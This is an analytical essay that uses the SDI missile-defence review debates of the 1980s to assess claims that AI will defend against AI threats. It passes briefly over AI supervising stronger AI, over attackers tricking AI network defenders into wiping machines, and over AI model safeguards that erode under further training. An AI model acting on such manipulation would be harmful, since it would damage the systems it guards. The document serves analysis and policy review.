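# Independent scientific review of claims that AI will defend against AI-enabled threats

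## Reagan's missile shield, its reviewers, and the claim that AI will protect us from AI

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), widely known as "Star Wars", was an American research programme on ways to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. President Ronald Reagan proposed it in 1983, and physicists, engineers and computer scientists argued in public for the rest of the decade over whether it could work. Many of their reports survive, so readers can check what question each group set out to answer, who paid for the work and what the group concluded.

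Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI), and some governments, now promise that AI will protect people from dangers AI itself creates. They say it will secure software, stop engineered pandemics and keep more powerful AI systems safe. Each of these promises is an attempt at a defence claim, meaning a statement that a technology will reduce the harm from a named threat to a named level by a named time. A review of such a claim is independent, as used here, if the developer does not control its authors, questions, funding or publication. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) is the best-documented case in which scientists tried to carry out an independent review of a defence claim.

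### The speech of March 1983

For decades the United States had relied on deterrence, the threat to answer a nuclear attack with another. In the 1960s both superpowers had tried to build interceptors that could stop incoming missiles, but neither found a design that the other could not overwhelm or fool. In 1972 they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which banned space-based systems and, after a later amendment, allowed each country a hundred interceptor launchers at a single site.

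Reagan disliked living under mutual threat and thought technology offered a way out. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative* (Reagan, 1983), delivered at the end of a televised speech on the military budget, he asked Americans to imagine that "we could intercept and destroy strategic ballistic missiles" before they landed. He called on the country's scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". He said the work would take years, probably decades, with failures along the way, and he conceded that a country with both a shield and missiles might look aggressive. That night he ordered a plan for research.

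Reagan appointed experts to assess the missile shield's feasibility ten weeks after the speech announcing it. He had drafted the speech's closing paragraphs himself five days before the broadcast, and only a handful of advisers saw them, according to Hafner (1985), in *Assessing the President's Vision*. Reagan told viewers that he had consulted his advisers carefully, including the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Lakoff and York (1989), in *A Shield in Space?*, reply that neither specialists in defence technology nor the cabinet reviewed the decision beforehand. They contrast this with the atomic and hydrogen bombs, where prominent scientists had told the president in advance that the weapon had a reasonable chance of working. Lakoff and York were open critics of SDI, but York had also been the Pentagon's first director of defence research and engineering, and knew how such decisions were normally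 made.

### Four phases of flight

A ballistic missile burns its engines for a few minutes and then coasts to its target. Defence planners divide the flight into four phases because each gives the defender a different target and a different amount of time. In *Directed Energy Missile Defense in Space*, the physicist Ashton Carter (1984) worked out the timetable for a hypothetical Soviet missile that flies like the American MX.

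In the boost phase, three rocket stages fire in sequence for just under three minutes and lift the payload to about 200 kilometres. Satellites can easily spot the hot exhaust. The missile is large and fragile, and it still carries all its warheads, which will fall far short if anything disrupts it before the engines stop. But the defender has only those few minutes to strike, and must do so from space over enemy territory.

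In the post-boost phase, a small platform with thrusters, called the "bus", carries the warheads, ten in Carter's example. Over the next 500 seconds or so, it adjusts its course before releasing each warhead towards its own target. It also drops decoys. Hitting the bus early in this phase still helps, but each release leaves fewer warheads on board to destroy.

In the next phase, midcourse, warheads and decoys coast together above the atmosphere. This lasts 20 to 30 minutes for an intercontinental missile, according to the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the report of a panel of computing experts. Midcourse is the longest phase and the one in which decoys are hardest to tell from warheads, because there is no air to slow a light decoy more than a heavy warhead. The defender's sensors have to distinguish them by other means.

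In the terminal phase, air resistance does that sorting. Objects meet the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 kilometres, a little over two minutes before impact, and the light ones fall behind. By the time they have, the defender may have as little as 40 seconds to act.

Planners concluded that they needed weapons for every phase, with each layer intercepting what the previous one had missed. The Department of Defense's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* (1984), the public summary of the first official study, put the most weight on the boost phase. A single future missile might release tens of warheads and hundreds of decoys, so destroying it early could leave the later layers with at least a hundred fewer objects to deal with. The largest attack the study considered involved over 3,000 missiles and 30,000 warheads. Submarine-launched missiles could shorten the timetable drastically,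 and it did not apply to bombers or cruise missiles, which SDI did not cover.

### The weapons and the office that ran the programme

Several of the proposed weapons were beams. Some lasers would have stayed on a missile until they burned through its skin, while others would have delivered one enormous pulse whose shock would collapse its structure. Designers considered putting the lasers in orbit or keeping them on the ground and bouncing their light off mirrors in space. The physicist Edward Teller promoted an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear bomb. According to an essay in The New York Review of Books, metal rods around the bomb would channel its X-rays towards several missiles at once, just before the explosion destroyed the device. Particle beams would have fired subatomic particles into a missile to wreck its internal components.

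The remaining weapons were interceptors that would destroy missiles by hitting them at high speed, without explosives. A rocket, or a gun driven by magnetic fields, would launch a homing projectile into the missile's path. The Eastport panel thought these interceptors were the most feasible weapons for early use.

All of this hardware would have needed sensors to find the targets and software to decide which weapon should fire at which object. The Pentagon's own study estimated that the software would take about ten million lines of code. Very little of the system existed in early 1984. Carter reported that nobody had yet built, even in a laboratory, a beam weapon or other device with the performance that boost-phase interception required.

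A new Pentagon office, the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO), took on the job of closing that distance. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger chose Lieutenant General James Abrahamson to lead the programme in March 1984 and gave the office its charter in April, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985). Under the charter, SDIO was to concentrate on non-nuclear weapons and keep open the option of deploying a limited defence early. Officially, it was doing research so that a later president and Congress could decide in the early 1990s whether to build anything. SDIO and its contractors were SDI's developer, the party that builds or promotes the defence.

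### Who reviewed it

The first reviewers worked for the government. James Fletcher, a former head of NASA, led more than 50 scientists and engineers who drew up the research plan. In their public summary, they called the challenges "great but not insurmountable". Hafner noticed that Fletcher was more careful before the Senate, where he said that the panel had reached its conclusion by taking an optimistic view.

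A second panel studied strategy and reached a different conclusion. Hoffman (1983), in *Ballistic Missile Defenses and U.S. National Security*, warned that a nearly leakproof defence might take a very long time or prove unattainable against Soviet efforts to defeat it, and recommended partial defences in the meantime. A third panel consisted of officials under Franklin Miller, but the executive branch refused to show Congress the panel's report.

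Congress had its own technical advisers at the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). OTA commissioned Carter's paper, produced a fuller report in 1985 at the request of two committees, and followed it with the more technical *SDI* (1988). SDIO meanwhile appointed the Eastport panel to advise it on computing.

The American Physical Society (APS), the physicists' professional body, began planning a study of beam weapons within eight months of the speech and released it in April 1987. The study found that such weapons fell short of the brightness they needed by "orders of magnitude", according to *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, a news article in AIP's *Physics Today*.

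The Union of Concerned Scientists, a private advocacy organisation, attacked the programme in 1984. That same year, scientists who supported SDI founded the George C. Marshall Institute, which argued for building a defence soon.

| Review | Date | Sponsor | Question | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fletcher panel | 1983 | Department of Defense | Which technologies deserve research? | Promising enough for a major effort |
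| Hoffman panel | 1983 | Department of Defense | What role could defences play in strategy? | Build partial defences first |
| Carter | 1984 | OTA | Could beam weapons in space protect the country? | Near-perfect defence too remote to base policy on |
| Union of Concerned Scientists | 1984 | Itself | Could a shield protect the population? | No |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1985 | Congress | What are the opportunities and risks? | Too early to say how effective an affordable system could be |
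| Eastport Study Group | 1985 | SDIO | Can computers run the battle? | Yes, if designers simplify the whole system |
| APS study | 1987 | APS | How far are beam weapons from what is needed? | Orders of magnitude |
| Marshall Institute | 1987 | Itself | Could a defence go up soon? | Yes, in the 1990s |
| Office of Technology Assessment | 1988 | Congress | Would the system survive attack, and would its software work? | Serious risk of catastrophic software failure in first real use |

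The verdicts conflict less than the column suggests because the reviewers were answering different questions. A physicist could consistently think that lasers deserved research money, that a modest defence of missile silos was feasible, and that no shield would protect cities. The Fletcher, Hoffman and Eastport panels do not meet the definition of an independent review, because SDIO or its parent department commissioned them. Their findings may still be right, and Hoffman's doubts about a leakproof shield carry some extra weight because they came from a commissioned panel.

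The advisory panel for OTA's 1985 report included both Richard Garwin, who had worked on the Union of Concerned Scientists' critique, and Frederick Seitz, a founder of the Marshall Institute.

### Three promises about AI

Nearly every large program contains flaws that let intruders in, and AI systems can search for these flaws far faster than people can. Those who claim AI will protect software expect defenders to gain a lasting advantage, because whoever maintains a program can search it first and fix the flaws.

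AI is promised as a defense against engineered pandemics, which are outbreaks of a germ that somebody has deliberately designed or altered. It would help catch suspicious orders for synthetic DNA, identify unfamiliar pathogens early, and speed up the design of vaccines and drugs.

The last promise concerns alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to act as the people responsible for it intend. Alignment is hard to check when the system can do things its overseers cannot follow. Under the proposal, AI systems would do much of the research or supervision that keeps other, often stronger systems acting as intended. The boldest version of the promise is that AI will solve alignment outright.

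Stated this generally, all three specify a threat but not a level of protection or a date. Reagan's speech had much the same gap. He identified missiles as the threat and set a very ambitious goal, but said only that it would take "probably decades".

The AI claim resembles SDI in more than its vague wording. In both cases, a political decision rests on a technical forecast. A government that expects a missile shield has grounds to fund it and to reconsider a treaty that forbids it. If AI will favour the defender, companies have grounds to keep releasing stronger models, and governments have less reason to stop them. Reviewers also have to judge both forecasts before the promised defence exists. AI tools already find software flaws, but that is some way short of a lasting advantage over attackers, much as a working laser was some way short of a missile defence.

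The cases differ in that AI supplies both the threat and the defence. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites security analyses in which AI companies found criminals and state-linked groups using AI tools in cyber operations. It also reports that several developers added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

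SDI had a weaker version of this problem. Carter observed that beam weapons would be better at destroying satellites than at stopping missiles, and the shield would have depended on satellites. But advances in American lasers did not improve Soviet missiles, so a reviewer could start from a fixed attack, say 30,000 warheads, and then ask how the Soviet Union might adapt. A reviewer of claims about AI defence cannot start from a fixed attack, because the advance that strengthens the defence may also be available to the attacker. In alignment, the two sides can have even more in common, because the supervising system may share its design and faults with the system it supervises.

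## What it means for a defence to work

Kumar Patel, who co-chaired the American Physical Society's study of beam weapons, told reporters at its presentation that the group had not said whether missile defence would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means." Nobody had settled on a design, which further research could fix. But research could not define "works", because that depended on what the government wanted a shield to do, and officials gave several answers.

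### SDI's shifting goal

Many people took Reagan's speech to promise a shield that nothing would get through. SDIO told OTA that neither it nor Reagan had ever embraced that goal, at least against a Soviet arsenal with no treaty limits. By 1987 SDIO was proposing to deploy a defence in three phases. The dates below come from OTA, which thought them very optimistic but arguably plausible.

| Phase | Dates | Purpose | Main weapons added |
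|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1995–2000 | Make Soviet planners less sure how an attack would turn out | Interceptor rockets in orbit and on the ground |
| Two | 2000–2010 | Stop the Soviet Union from destroying many military targets | Faster interceptors, with sensors to tell warheads from decoys |
| Three | 2005–2015 | Eliminate the threat from nuclear missiles | Lasers on the ground, with mirrors in orbit |

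The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization (SDIO)'s *Report to the Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* (1988) listed the official missions as enhancing deterrence, limiting damage and denying Soviet war aims. A "thoroughly effective defense" remained the long-term objective, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked only for a minimum level of performance from the early phases. The Office of Technology Assessment noticed that SDIO's reports to Congress no longer mentioned the "assured survival" of the population, although other SDIO documents still used a similar phrase.

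A defence can fail badly at protecting people and still strengthen deterrence. OTA estimated that phase one might destroy from a few to a modest fraction of the attacking warheads. SDIO argued that this would be enough to upset Soviet plans. OTA recorded several objections: Soviet planners already had to allow for missiles that would not fire properly, the United States could complicate their plans more cheaply by making its own missiles mobile, and a Soviet shield would create the same uncertainty for American planners. The effect on deterrence is also harder to assess than a technical property such as a laser's brightness, because it depends on how confident Soviet generals feel, which physicists cannot measure.

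### What a claim has to specify

A reviewer needs to know five things about a defence: its function, the attacker it will face, the level of protection, the date and the cost. If one is missing, the developer can usually interpret the claim so that the defence succeeded. SDIO's phase one was fairly well specified, with a function, an attacker (the missile force that analysts expected the Soviet Union to have in the mid-1990s) and a rough date. The level of protection was vaguer, at least in public, where SDIO's analysts said the system could protect a useful fraction of selected targets. OTA found the cost very uncertain.

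The claim that AI will secure software could be assessed if it were narrowed to, for example, a prediction that by the end of 2029 a specific AI tool will halve the number of successful ransomware attacks on American hospitals by criminals with equally good AI, for less than a stated sum per hospital. The attacker matters a great deal, because a tool that stops a teenager with downloaded software may do nothing against a state that has studied the network for months. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, a review of the arguments on both sides, Lohn (2025) distinguishes states, criminals, terrorists, political activists, thrill seekers and insiders.

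How to measure success is just as unsettled. Lohn found that people who ask whether attackers or defenders have the advantage may be asking about money spent, damage done, political pressure or inconvenience, such as having to remember thirty passwords. A defence could do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

### Layers, and faults that layers share

Leakage, the share of attacks that gets through, falls quickly when a defence has several layers. Suppose that layer i stops a proportion p_i of the warheads that reach it, and that the layers succeed or fail independently of one another. The leakage L through n layers is then

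L = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

If a defence has three layers and each stops 90% of the warheads that reach it, an attack of 10,000 warheads shrinks to 1,000, then 100, then 10, so the whole system stops 99.9%. If each layer stops only 70%, 270 warheads get through. Even ten warheads could destroy ten cities, so letting 0.1% through might count as success or failure depending on the goal.

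The formula holds only if the layers are independent. If the Soviet Union builds a decoy that fools the sensors of both later layers, so that each stops 30% of the warheads instead of 90%, leakage rises to 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 4.9%, or 490 warheads.

A fault in shared software, such as the catastrophic failure that OTA feared, could be worse. OTA defined such a failure as the loss of at least 90% of the system's performance, a threshold it acknowledged was arbitrary, but did not give a numerical probability for one. As an illustration, if the chance were 5% and the fault disabled every layer, ten warheads would get through in 95 cases out of 100 and all 10,000 would get through in the other five. The average would be about 510. Adding a fourth 90% layer that runs on the same software would cut the number getting through from ten to one when the software works, but would lower the average only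 to about 501.

Computer networks also have layers of defence. Lohn describes an attacker who must get past a firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program and then move data without looking suspicious. Some flaws bypass most of these layers. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software, let attackers read private information straight from servers that had to be open to the public. AI could introduce new shared faults, because a weakness in one popular AI defender might expose many organisations at once. Lohn thinks that instructing AI systems to vary their methods might be enough to reduce this risk. A reviewer would want to measure whether this works, since two copies of a model with different instructions may still overlook the same flaw.

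Leakage is also a proportion, and AI may change the total number of attempts. If attackers make ten times as many attempts, defenders have to cut leakage to a tenth to keep the number of break-ins the same.

### The same leakage, twice the survivors

OTA worked through an example in which the defender's choice of what to protect matters more than the number of warheads it stops. An attacker fires 2,000 warheads at 1,000 targets. Half the targets face one warhead each, and the other half face three each. The defender has 1,000 interceptors that always hit.

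If the defender picks warheads at random, each warhead has a 50% chance of getting through. Of the 500 targets facing one warhead, 250 survive. A target facing three survives only if the defender stops all three, a one-in-eight chance, so about 62 of those survive. In total, about 312 targets survive.

If the defender instead waits to see where the warheads are heading, it can first protect the targets that need the fewest interceptors. It uses 500 interceptors to save all 500 targets facing one warhead. The remaining 500 interceptors, used three per target, save another 166 targets, for a total of 666. In both cases about half the warheads get through, so a reviewer who looked only at leakage would see no difference between the two defences.

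This tactic, which SDIO called adaptive preferential defence, suits missile silos because a country that keeps two-thirds of its silos can still retaliate, whichever ones survive. But a city has so many points to aim at that saving a third or a half of them would probably not save the city, and blast and fire would spread into the defended parts. The tactic also requires the defender to know where each warhead is going and which objects are decoys. OTA doubted that phase one could do this reliably, especially if the Soviet Union deployed warheads that could change course.

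### The Nitze criteria

SDIO accepted that any missile defence it offered had to be effective, survivable, and cheaper to extend than to overcome. These three tests are known as the Nitze criteria, after the arms-control adviser Paul Nitze.

Weapons in orbit would have had serious trouble surviving an attack. OTA expected that by the mid-1990s the Soviet Union could have many fast rockets carrying nuclear warheads to destroy satellites. Such a warhead destroys satellites over so wide a radius that it might not need to home in on its target. SDIO replied that shielding, manoeuvring and shooting back could meet the threat. OTA also found that neither SDIO nor its contractors had seriously studied what would happen if both countries put comparable defences in space, a situation in which each side might gain by firing first.

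AI systems used for defence can also be attacked. Lohn points out that an attacker who can trick an AI system guarding a network may get it to shut down programs or wipe machines.

The cost test compares what it costs the attacker to add a weapon with what it costs the defender to counter it. In an invented example, the Soviet Union can add a warhead for $5 million. An American interceptor costs $3 million and hits 80% of the time, so firing two at each warhead lets 4% of warheads through. To keep that share at 4%, the United States has to spend $6 million for every $5 million the Soviet Union spends, so the defence narrowly fails the test, with a cost ratio of 1.2.

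Then the Soviet Union adds nine decoys to each new warhead, at $100,000 apiece. If American sensors cannot pick out the warhead, the defender needs 20 interceptors to cover all ten objects. The interceptors cost $60 million, while the warhead and its decoys cost $5.9 million, a ratio of about ten. If better sensors can rule out eight of the nine decoys, the defender needs only four interceptors and the ratio drops to about two, before counting the cost of the sensors. When a developer reports a cheaper interceptor, the reviewer therefore also needs to know how well the sensors rule out decoys and what those sensors cost.

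The cost test cannot always show whether a defence works, because a determined attacker may be willing to pay more than the defender. It is also hard to apply to AI. Lohn notes that estimates of the cost of an offensive cyber operation vary by six orders of magnitude, which is too wide a range to support a ratio like the ones above.

*The Adversarial Discount* (2026) proposes a related measure based on effectiveness. It divides the harm that one more unit of offensive AI would add by the harm that one more unit of defensive AI would remove. If the ratio is below 1, the extra unit of defence removes more harm than the extra unit of offence adds. The ratio changes as both sides invest, partly because attackers can use AI to erode the value of the defender's AI, so a ratio that favours the defender today may not last.

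### The threat on the day of deployment

A countermeasure is a step an attacker takes to defeat or get round a defence. Decoys and anti-satellite weapons are countermeasures, and so is a faster missile. According to OTA, boosters that burned out in about 120 to 140 seconds, slightly quicker than the modern missiles of the time, would have made the orbiting interceptors much less effective in the boost phase. (The Defense Department kept OTA's detailed chapters on countermeasures out of the public report.)

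The APS study group pointed out that the longer a defence takes to build, the longer the attacker has to respond. It did not expect anyone to deploy a substantial beam defence before 2000. It thought that by then a defence designed against the missiles of 1987 would probably be inadequate, and the attacker might even have its own beam weapons.

OTA reached a similar conclusion about rockets. Phase one would soon need additions just to maintain its initial performance. OTA saw only a few reasons to commit to it before anyone had shown that the later phases were feasible. The government might trust engineers to solve the remaining problems later, accept a defence that got worse as Soviet missiles improved, or expect the Soviet Union to join in reducing missiles.

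Countermeasures have drawbacks for the attacker. A missile that burns faster may carry less, which leaves less room for convincing decoys, and OTA thought this might make the defender's job easier in midcourse. A fair test therefore shouldn't give the attacker every possible countermeasure at once. It should use the attack that an opponent could plausibly mount on the date the defence goes into service. For an AI defence, that means an attacker with the AI models available on that date, rather than those available when the developer ran its tests.

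### Who gains when both sides improve?

Some researchers have tried to answer this question with general models of the offence–defence balance, the relative advantage of attackers and defenders given the tools both have. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) describes it as a comparison of what each side must invest to win. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to beat a defender who spends $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1.

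Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, argue that the ratio can change as budgets grow. For example, half a wall along a country's border is much less than half as useful as a whole one, because an invader can go round it. If both sides double their spending and the wall now covers the whole border, the defender gains.

They apply the idea to software with a simple model. A program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D. The attacker can use only flaws that the defender has missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

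S = A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N. Let there be 100 flaws and let both sides search equally hard. When each finds 10, the attacker can expect 9 that the defender missed. When each finds 50, the attacker has 25. At 90 each the number falls back to 9, and at 100 it is zero. More searching by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern wherever the defender can eventually cover every point of attack and covering a point is enough to protect it. They doubt that missile defence qualifies. For missiles fired at a ship in a single salvo, they use a standard formula for the expected number of hits:

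hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

Here A is the number of attacking missiles, D the number of interceptors, P the chance that an interceptor hits and Q the chance that a missile that gets through strikes the ship. With three interceptors per missile and P at 90%, the last term is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, the same as the three-layer leakage above. If A and D both grow tenfold, ten times as many missiles hit the ship. The defender could avoid this only by launching so many interceptors that they would get in one another's way.

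SDI is a poor guide to software in one important respect, because repairing a flaw closes it to every attacker, while stopping a missile does nothing about the next one. The optimistic case for AI in cybersecurity depends on this difference and on the software model's assumptions being true.

One assumption is that attacker and defender find flaws independently. AI may make this false in a way that helps the defender. If both sides use similar tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the attacker will have fewer left to exploit.

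The model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws, which seems a much riskier assumption. Lohn expects AI to speed up programming and so give defenders more code to protect. Majumdar and Chavan (2026) show how much this assumption can matter for attacks on AI systems themselves in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*. They prove that a defender will eventually block every attack on a finite list if each round of testing has at least some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack, repairs work, and later updates do not undo them. With 1,000 possible attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, their bound gives the defender at least a 95% chance of blocking them all within 991 rounds.

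If the list keeps growing, the guarantee is weaker. Each attack is still blocked eventually, but at every moment there may be another that isn't blocked yet, and an attacker needs only one. Majumdar and Chavan give the example of AI models that accept longer and longer inputs, which make new attacks possible. Their other conditions are also hard to meet, because further training can weaken an AI model's earlier safeguards.

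In *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, Lohn and Jackson (2022) examine how quickly new software flaws become harder to find. In the data they use, the rate of discovery falls as a power of time, t^(−k). For basic fuzzing, which feeds a program random inputs until something breaks, k is about 3. New flaws soon become rare, so a faster tool lets the defender finish sooner, perhaps before releasing the program. For groups of human researchers, k is about 0.4, and the total keeps growing, so searching ten times as long finds roughly four times as many flaws. Lohn and Jackson conclude that AI that merely speeds up the search should help defenders, but that AI that searches as inventively as people might do more harm than good. Their warning applies only if defenders cannot repair flaws as fast as the AI finds them.

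Defenders were slow to install repairs in the 2010s data that Lohn and Jackson used. About 80% of flaws had a patch, or corrective update, by the time they became public. Yet after 100 days only about half of computers had the patches for half of the flaws. Administrators hesitate to install patches because a faulty update can do as much damage as an attack. In the model, writing every patch instantly would cut the peak share of exposed computers by only about 13%, while installing patches five times faster would cut it by about 25%. If AI could write both patches and attack code instantly, 30% more computers would be exposed after 100 days than without AI. AI that tested updates well enough for administrators to trust them could change that result.

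Lohn and Jackson also modelled phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive emails and hopes that somebody clicks before anybody raises the alarm. The attacker's chance of success in their model depends on whether only the attack improves or the defence does too. When 3% of recipients click, the attacker does best by sending 26 messages and has a 28% chance of getting in unnoticed. If AI writes the messages and 30% click, the chance rises to 84%. If automatic filters also improve enough to catch a quarter of the messages, it falls back to 28%, and the attacker does best by sending only two.

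All of these models leave out attackers' capacity to exploit flaws. According to *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, attackers already have more flaws available than they can exploit. Where that is true, fixing some of them may not reduce attacks much, and AI that gives attackers more capacity could increase attacks even if it finds no new flaws.

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do and, without building a model, asked how AI might affect each. He concluded that there was no single answer. Expert-level AI, if widely available, could let a small clinic protect itself as well as a large company does now. But the best human attackers are thought to be able to breach almost any target given enough time, and equally skilled AI attackers might often succeed too. Lohn thinks defenders could fare better if AI found and fixed most flaws before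 attackers reached them, or if it helped programmers write more software that they can prove secure.

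## Measuring the gap between what exists and what is needed

The APS study group could not say whether a missile shield would work, so it instead compared the power a beam weapon would need to destroy a missile in flight with the power that laboratory beams had already reached. A defence's feasibility gap is the ratio of the performance it needs to the performance demonstrated so far. Physicists often state such gaps in powers of ten, or orders of magnitude, so a weapon that is 10,000 times too weak is four orders of magnitude short.

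### From a missile's skin to a laser's power

In a passage that AIP quoted, the group explained that the required brightness depends on how much energy it takes to destroy the target, how well the beam travels and how far it has to go. Carter had already done this calculation for an orbiting laser in his 1984 paper for the Office of Technology Assessment.

He first estimated that a solid-fuelled missile could absorb about 10 kilojoules (kJ) on each square centimetre of its skin before it failed. A 100-watt light bulb uses that much energy in 100 seconds.

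The next factor was range, because a laser beam spreads as it travels, even with a perfect mirror. The smallest possible angle of spread, in radians, is about 1.2 times the light's wavelength divided by the mirror's diameter. Carter's laser burned hydrogen and fluorine to produce infrared light with a wavelength of 2.7 micrometres. With a mirror 10 metres wide, its beam would make a spot 1.3 metres across at 4,000 kilometres.

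Then he could work out the time. A 20-megawatt (MW) laser would deliver 1.5 kilowatts to each square centimetre of that spot, so it would have to hold the beam on the missile for 6.6 seconds. In general,

B = H × R² / t

where H is the energy per unit area that destroys the missile, R is the range and t is the time the laser can spend on each missile. B is the brightness, meaning the laser's power divided by the size of the cone into which it shines. At half the range, the same laser needs only a quarter of the time, about 1.7 seconds.

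The time available for each missile depends on how many the Soviet Union launches at once. Carter assumed 1,400 missiles, each within reach for 150 seconds, at an average range of 2,000 kilometres. One laser could destroy about 90, so the defence would need 15 lasers overhead. Because satellites keep moving, only about one in eleven would be in the right place when the attack came, so the United States would need about 160 in orbit. If Soviet engineers coated and spun their missiles to withstand 60 kJ per square centimetre, the defence would need six times as many satellites, or lasers six times as bright.

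Optics fixes the form of this equation, but several of its inputs are guesses about Soviet missiles and American satellites. Carter thought estimates of how much a future missile could withstand were reliable to within a factor of two or three. For the Soviet missiles then in service, the uncertainty was about a factor of ten. A laser that seems three times too weak might therefore be good enough, but these uncertainties are too small to make up for a shortfall of 10,000 times.

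### What the study group found

*Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology*, published by Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis and their colleagues in April 1987, set out how far each type of beam had to improve. The table gives its main figures for lasers. The first row includes a correction the study group made after critics found a mistake.

| Laser | Demonstrated | Needed | Gap |
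|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride (chemical) | Over 200 kW, corrected to over 1 MW | 20 MW | 100 times, corrected to 20 |
| Iodine (chemical) | 5 kW | About 500 MW, as the gap implies | 100,000 times |
| Excimer | 10 kJ per pulse | 100,000 kJ per pulse | 10,000 times |
| Free-electron, at 1 micrometre | 1 MW at peak | 100,000 to 1,000,000 MW at peak | 100,000 to 1,000,000 times |

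An excimer laser gets its light from short-lived molecules such as krypton fluoride. A free-electron laser gets it from a beam of electrons that wiggles through a magnetic field. The group also found that the accelerators for neutral particle beams, which fire fast-moving atoms, needed to improve a hundredfold in both voltage and the share of time they could run. It gave no figure for the X-ray laser, because researchers had yet to confirm much of the physics.

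The fluoride lasers had the smallest gap, but Bloembergen and colleagues reported that specialists considered them less attractive than excimer or free-electron lasers, partly because their long wavelengths require large mirrors. A government that chose which weapon to fund based on the gap alone might have picked the wrong one.

The rest of the equipment also fell short. Turbulent air blurs the beam of a ground-based laser, which engineers can correct by bending a mirror with many small motors called actuators. Experiments had used fewer than 100 actuators, and a weapon would need more than 10,000. Clouds could also block the beam. The group calculated that five widely separated lasers would give a 99.7% chance that at least one had clear sky, and seven would give 99.97%. Both figures imply that clouds would block any one site about 31% of the time.

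All these improvements had to fit together. A more powerful laser, for example, can damage its own mirrors unless they absorb less of the beam and have better cooling.

The group wrote that there was too little information to decide whether beam weapons could reach the required performance. Even in the best circumstances, obtaining that information would take "a decade or more of intensive research", and building the weapons would take more time after that. Designers of a large system usually settle the technology several years before deployment and the basic science more than a decade before, so the group did not foresee substantial deployment before 2000.

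The study did not review interceptors, except where they might support beam weapons, and it did not estimate costs or staffing. It identified software and the overall complexity of the system as important problems but did not examine them in detail. George Pake, who chaired the committee that reviewed the study, noted that SDIO had shifted its emphasis to interceptors while the study group was still working.

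Carter had warned about this weakness in the Office of Technology Assessment paper. He wrote that comparing today's laser with the one required can make building the right laser seem the same as building a defence. A laser could reach full power and still be too expensive or too easy to shoot down.

### The critics' case

On 19 May 1987, three physicists attacked the study before a group of House Republicans. Frederick Seitz, a former APS president, chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee. Lowell Wood worked at Livermore and Gregory Canavan at Los Alamos, the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Their statements are in the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization's *Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987).

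Seitz called the study unworthy of serious consideration. Wood and Canavan listed errors by factors of 10 to 100 and said that all of them made missile defence look harder than it was. The charge is serious because careless mistakes should fall in both directions. Wood and Canavan suggested that the study group had expected missile defence to be very difficult and so had not checked results that fit that expectation.

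They were right about the fluoride laser. The summary put its power at just over 200 kilowatts, while the body of the same report put it at more than 1 megawatt. Physics Today (1987) traced the mistake to the study's security review. SDIO had made the group lower the figure, and when it later relented, the group corrected the chapter but forgot the summary. The journal version gave the right power, which reduced the gap from a factor of 100 to a factor of 20.

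Wood and Canavan thought the true gap was a factor of less than ten. They argued that a 5 MW laser with a 4-metre mirror could destroy the missiles the Soviet Union already had, and that this was less than three times the power already demonstrated. *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), published in November, contains both sides' arguments on this and nine other points. Bloembergen and Patel replied that they had calculated for the tougher missiles a defence would actually face. They also pointed out that nobody could scale the record-setting laser up to much higher power, so a successful weapon would need a different design, which nobody had demonstrated. This second objection still holds, and even the corrected ratio of 20 understates how hard the task was.

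The dispute over excimer lasers was harder to follow. The group wanted pulses of 100 megajoules (MJ), ten times a second, which comes to 1,000 MW, or 1 gigawatt (GW). Wood and Canavan put the group's numbers into the group's own formula and got 6 MW, about 160 times less. They assumed that 5 kJ per square centimetre would destroy a missile and that the beam would make a spot with a radius of 10 centimetres:

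5 kJ/cm² × π × (10 cm)² ≈ 1.6 MJ

The laser would have to produce about 6 MJ per pulse, since only a quarter of the energy would reach the target. Firing once a second, it would need 6 MW.

Much of the supposed error comes from comparing one laser with ten. Canavan's total of 60 MW was for ten lasers sharing the work, as he explained in the November debate. The group's 1 GW was for a single laser that would engage every missile. The two totals differ by a factor of about 16.

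That factor comes from the size of the spot. Patel at first told Physics Today that the formula was meant for X-rays and that the group should have labelled it more clearly. He and Bloembergen gave a better answer in the debate with Canavan. They said the 10-centimetre figure was the smallest spot for which the formula was valid, so it was a guide to how large a spot to test in experiments. They expected a real beam, which would have to cross the atmosphere and bounce off mirrors in orbit, to make a spot of 30 centimetres to a metre. This would require at least 25 MJ at the target and so 100 MJ at the laser.

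If those sizes are diameters, the same formula gives anything from 14 MJ to nearly 160 MJ at the laser, so the group's figure of 100 MJ looks less certain than its summary suggested. Canavan had a reasonable argument that the group had overstated the gap, but even his figure of 6 MJ was about 600 times what excimer lasers had achieved.

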